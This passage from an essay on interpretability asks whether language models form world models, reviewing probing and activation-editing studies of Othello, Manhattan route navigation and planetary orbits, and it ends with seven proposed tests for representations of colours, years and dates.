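Rings and curves suggest Shea's second kind of relation, correspondence. On a map, for example, the distances between points correspond to the distances between places. A state with this property is a *structural representation*, and it is a stronger candidate for a concept than a state that only correlates with something.

But correspondences are easy to find if the researcher can choose how to measure distance, so a correspondence explains something only if the system uses the relations among the points. A driver who looks up "Union Station" in a map's index and reads the telephone number beside it is using the map, but not its layout. Similarly, a model that takes a month from a ring but adds it as an ordinary number doesn't use the ring's distances in the addition.

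Another problem is what the layout corresponds to. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic output that their makers define, and do not directly represent the world. GPT-2's uneven curve of years, for example, distorts the timeline but may accurately reflect how people write about years. To decide whether the model misrepresents time, one must first decide whether it represents time at all. Yetman deliberately leaves this question open.

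### A board that changes with every move

Another objection is that a map or a calendar is static, whereas many researchers reserve "world model" for something that can be run to predict what follows from an event or an action. Gurnee and Tegmark accept this distinction. They claim only that Llama-2 models possess "basic ingredients of a world model", and say that the models' maps of space and time "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model". They conjecture, but don't show, that the maps belong to such a model.

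The standard example of something closer to a running model comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing pieces on an eight-by-eight board, and each move turns over the opposing pieces it traps. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on millions of game transcripts that listed only the squares played, such as A4 or E6, with no board and no rules. To predict legal moves reliably, the model needs some way to track pieces that may change colour many times.

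According to Yetman's account of the experiments, the model's moves were legal up to 99.99% of the time. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on games that left out a quarter of the ways a game can unfold. On ordinary games, including continuations from the missing part, 99.98% of its moves were still legal. A table of memorised positions could not do that, but a looser kind of memory that treats new games like similar old ones might. Yetman argues that a system which groups inputs by similarity already represents the features it groups them by. That is fair, but those features could be patterns in the list of moves rather than pieces on a board.

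Editing a model's activations can test whether it uses the information a probe finds. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on an Othello model with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", then added a vector to the residual stream at each layer to change the owner of one piece. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, although the input moves were the same, so the model had a record of the board and used it. Late in a game, however, it often computed its move before it had finished computing the board, probably because almost every empty square is then a legal move.

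Othello is a more demanding case than a list of years because the model has to update its record of the board after every move. Date arithmetic is a smaller equivalent, since each passing day changes one date to the next. Years and colours have no obvious rule of this kind for getting from one state to another.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

The Othello results suggest checking a model's predictions and then probing for the hidden state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a model can pass both checks without a coherent picture of its domain. Their explanation starts with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

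They therefore compared the longer continuations a model allows after different histories. They treated the domain as a set of states, with a rule for which state each token leads to. Histories that end in the same state should permit the same continuations, and the *compression* score measures how often the model meets this condition. When histories end in different states, their continuations should differ, and *distinction recall* measures how many of the real differences the model detects.

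The main experiment used turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route, then tested them with and without detours. For a detour, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. The last column shows the results when they replaced 10% of turns.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
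|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest paths, with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first model found the true shortest path in 97% of cases, and a linear probe could usually read its current intersection from its activations. But the model almost always failed after a few detours. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets.

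The random-walk result also shows that the compression score is strict. That model handled every 10% detour test but scored only 0.50. If a model wrongly treats two histories differently on even one continuation, the pair counts as a complete failure. A model that made independent errors on 1% of continuations would fail about half of all pairs if 69 continuations were checked for each pair. Occasional random errors cannot explain the bad map, though. Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one than the model's map was.

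They found similar gaps elsewhere. Of Li and colleagues' two Othello models, the one trained on artificial games did well on the new measures and the one trained on championship games did poorly, although both passed the older tests. They also gave language models from Llama-2 to GPT-4 puzzles in which the models had to work out who sat where from a few clues. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but had a compression score of only 0.21, and the best score was 0.53. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The problem with the older tests remains, and it applies directly to dates, because a probe that identifies the year of a song, like one that identifies an intersection, does not test how the model gets from one year or intersection to another.

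### From orbits to forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, tested what a trained model carries over to a new task. The group trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving round a sun, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. When they searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different, meaningless law for each of five samples. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not contain the distance.

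They also trained Othello models on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A model that relied on the board should give the same answer after two different games that reach the same position. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.703 on this test, and a transformer that had not learned it scored 0.708. Mamba models, which have a different design, often reconstructed a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the true one.

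This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' findings, despite the apparent conflict, because the experiments test different things. Editing shows that a model uses the board when it predicts moves. Further training shows whether the model relies on the board when it learns something else. It may learn a shortcut even if the board is still available in its activations, so a record that is useful for one task isn't necessarily a general-purpose model.

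Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. The model had to learn which tokens were neighbours, and learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of 0.86, yet a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Gurnee and Tegmark's date probes scored about the same on Llama-2-70B. The two cases differ in many ways, but the orbit shows that a probe can reach this score even when much of the local order is missing.

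Liu and colleagues gave the model continuous coordinates and added noise to its training examples, and it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces. Training on sequence prediction can therefore produce either a Keplerian or a Newtonian model, depending on the design. This gives limited support to the idea that language models form world models, because they read discrete tokens and use long contexts, the two conditions that Liu and colleagues had to change.

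### Tests for colours, years and dates

These arguments suggest seven tests for the findings on colours, years and calendar dates:

1. Do the activations carry more information about the concept than spelling, static word vectors or a suitable control task can account for?
2. Does the layout appear without training on the target coordinates, and does it match the spacing of the real values as well as their order?
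3. Does changing only this part of the activation change the answer as predicted, while an equally large change in another direction does not? Lee and colleagues define use relative to a specified intervention, so the researcher should state the change in advance.
4. Does the model compute with the relations in the layout? If it adds months by moving round a ring, for example, crossing from December to January should be no harder than any other step.
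5. When the model gives a wrong answer, is the activation in the wrong place, and does moving it to the right place correct the answer?
6. Do different routes to the same value have the same consequences? "Two days after Sunday" and "the day before Wednesday" should lead to the same continuations, and a changed date should affect every question that depends on it.
7. Does the structure follow the world where the text gives a misleading picture of it, and does it help with tasks unlike those in training?
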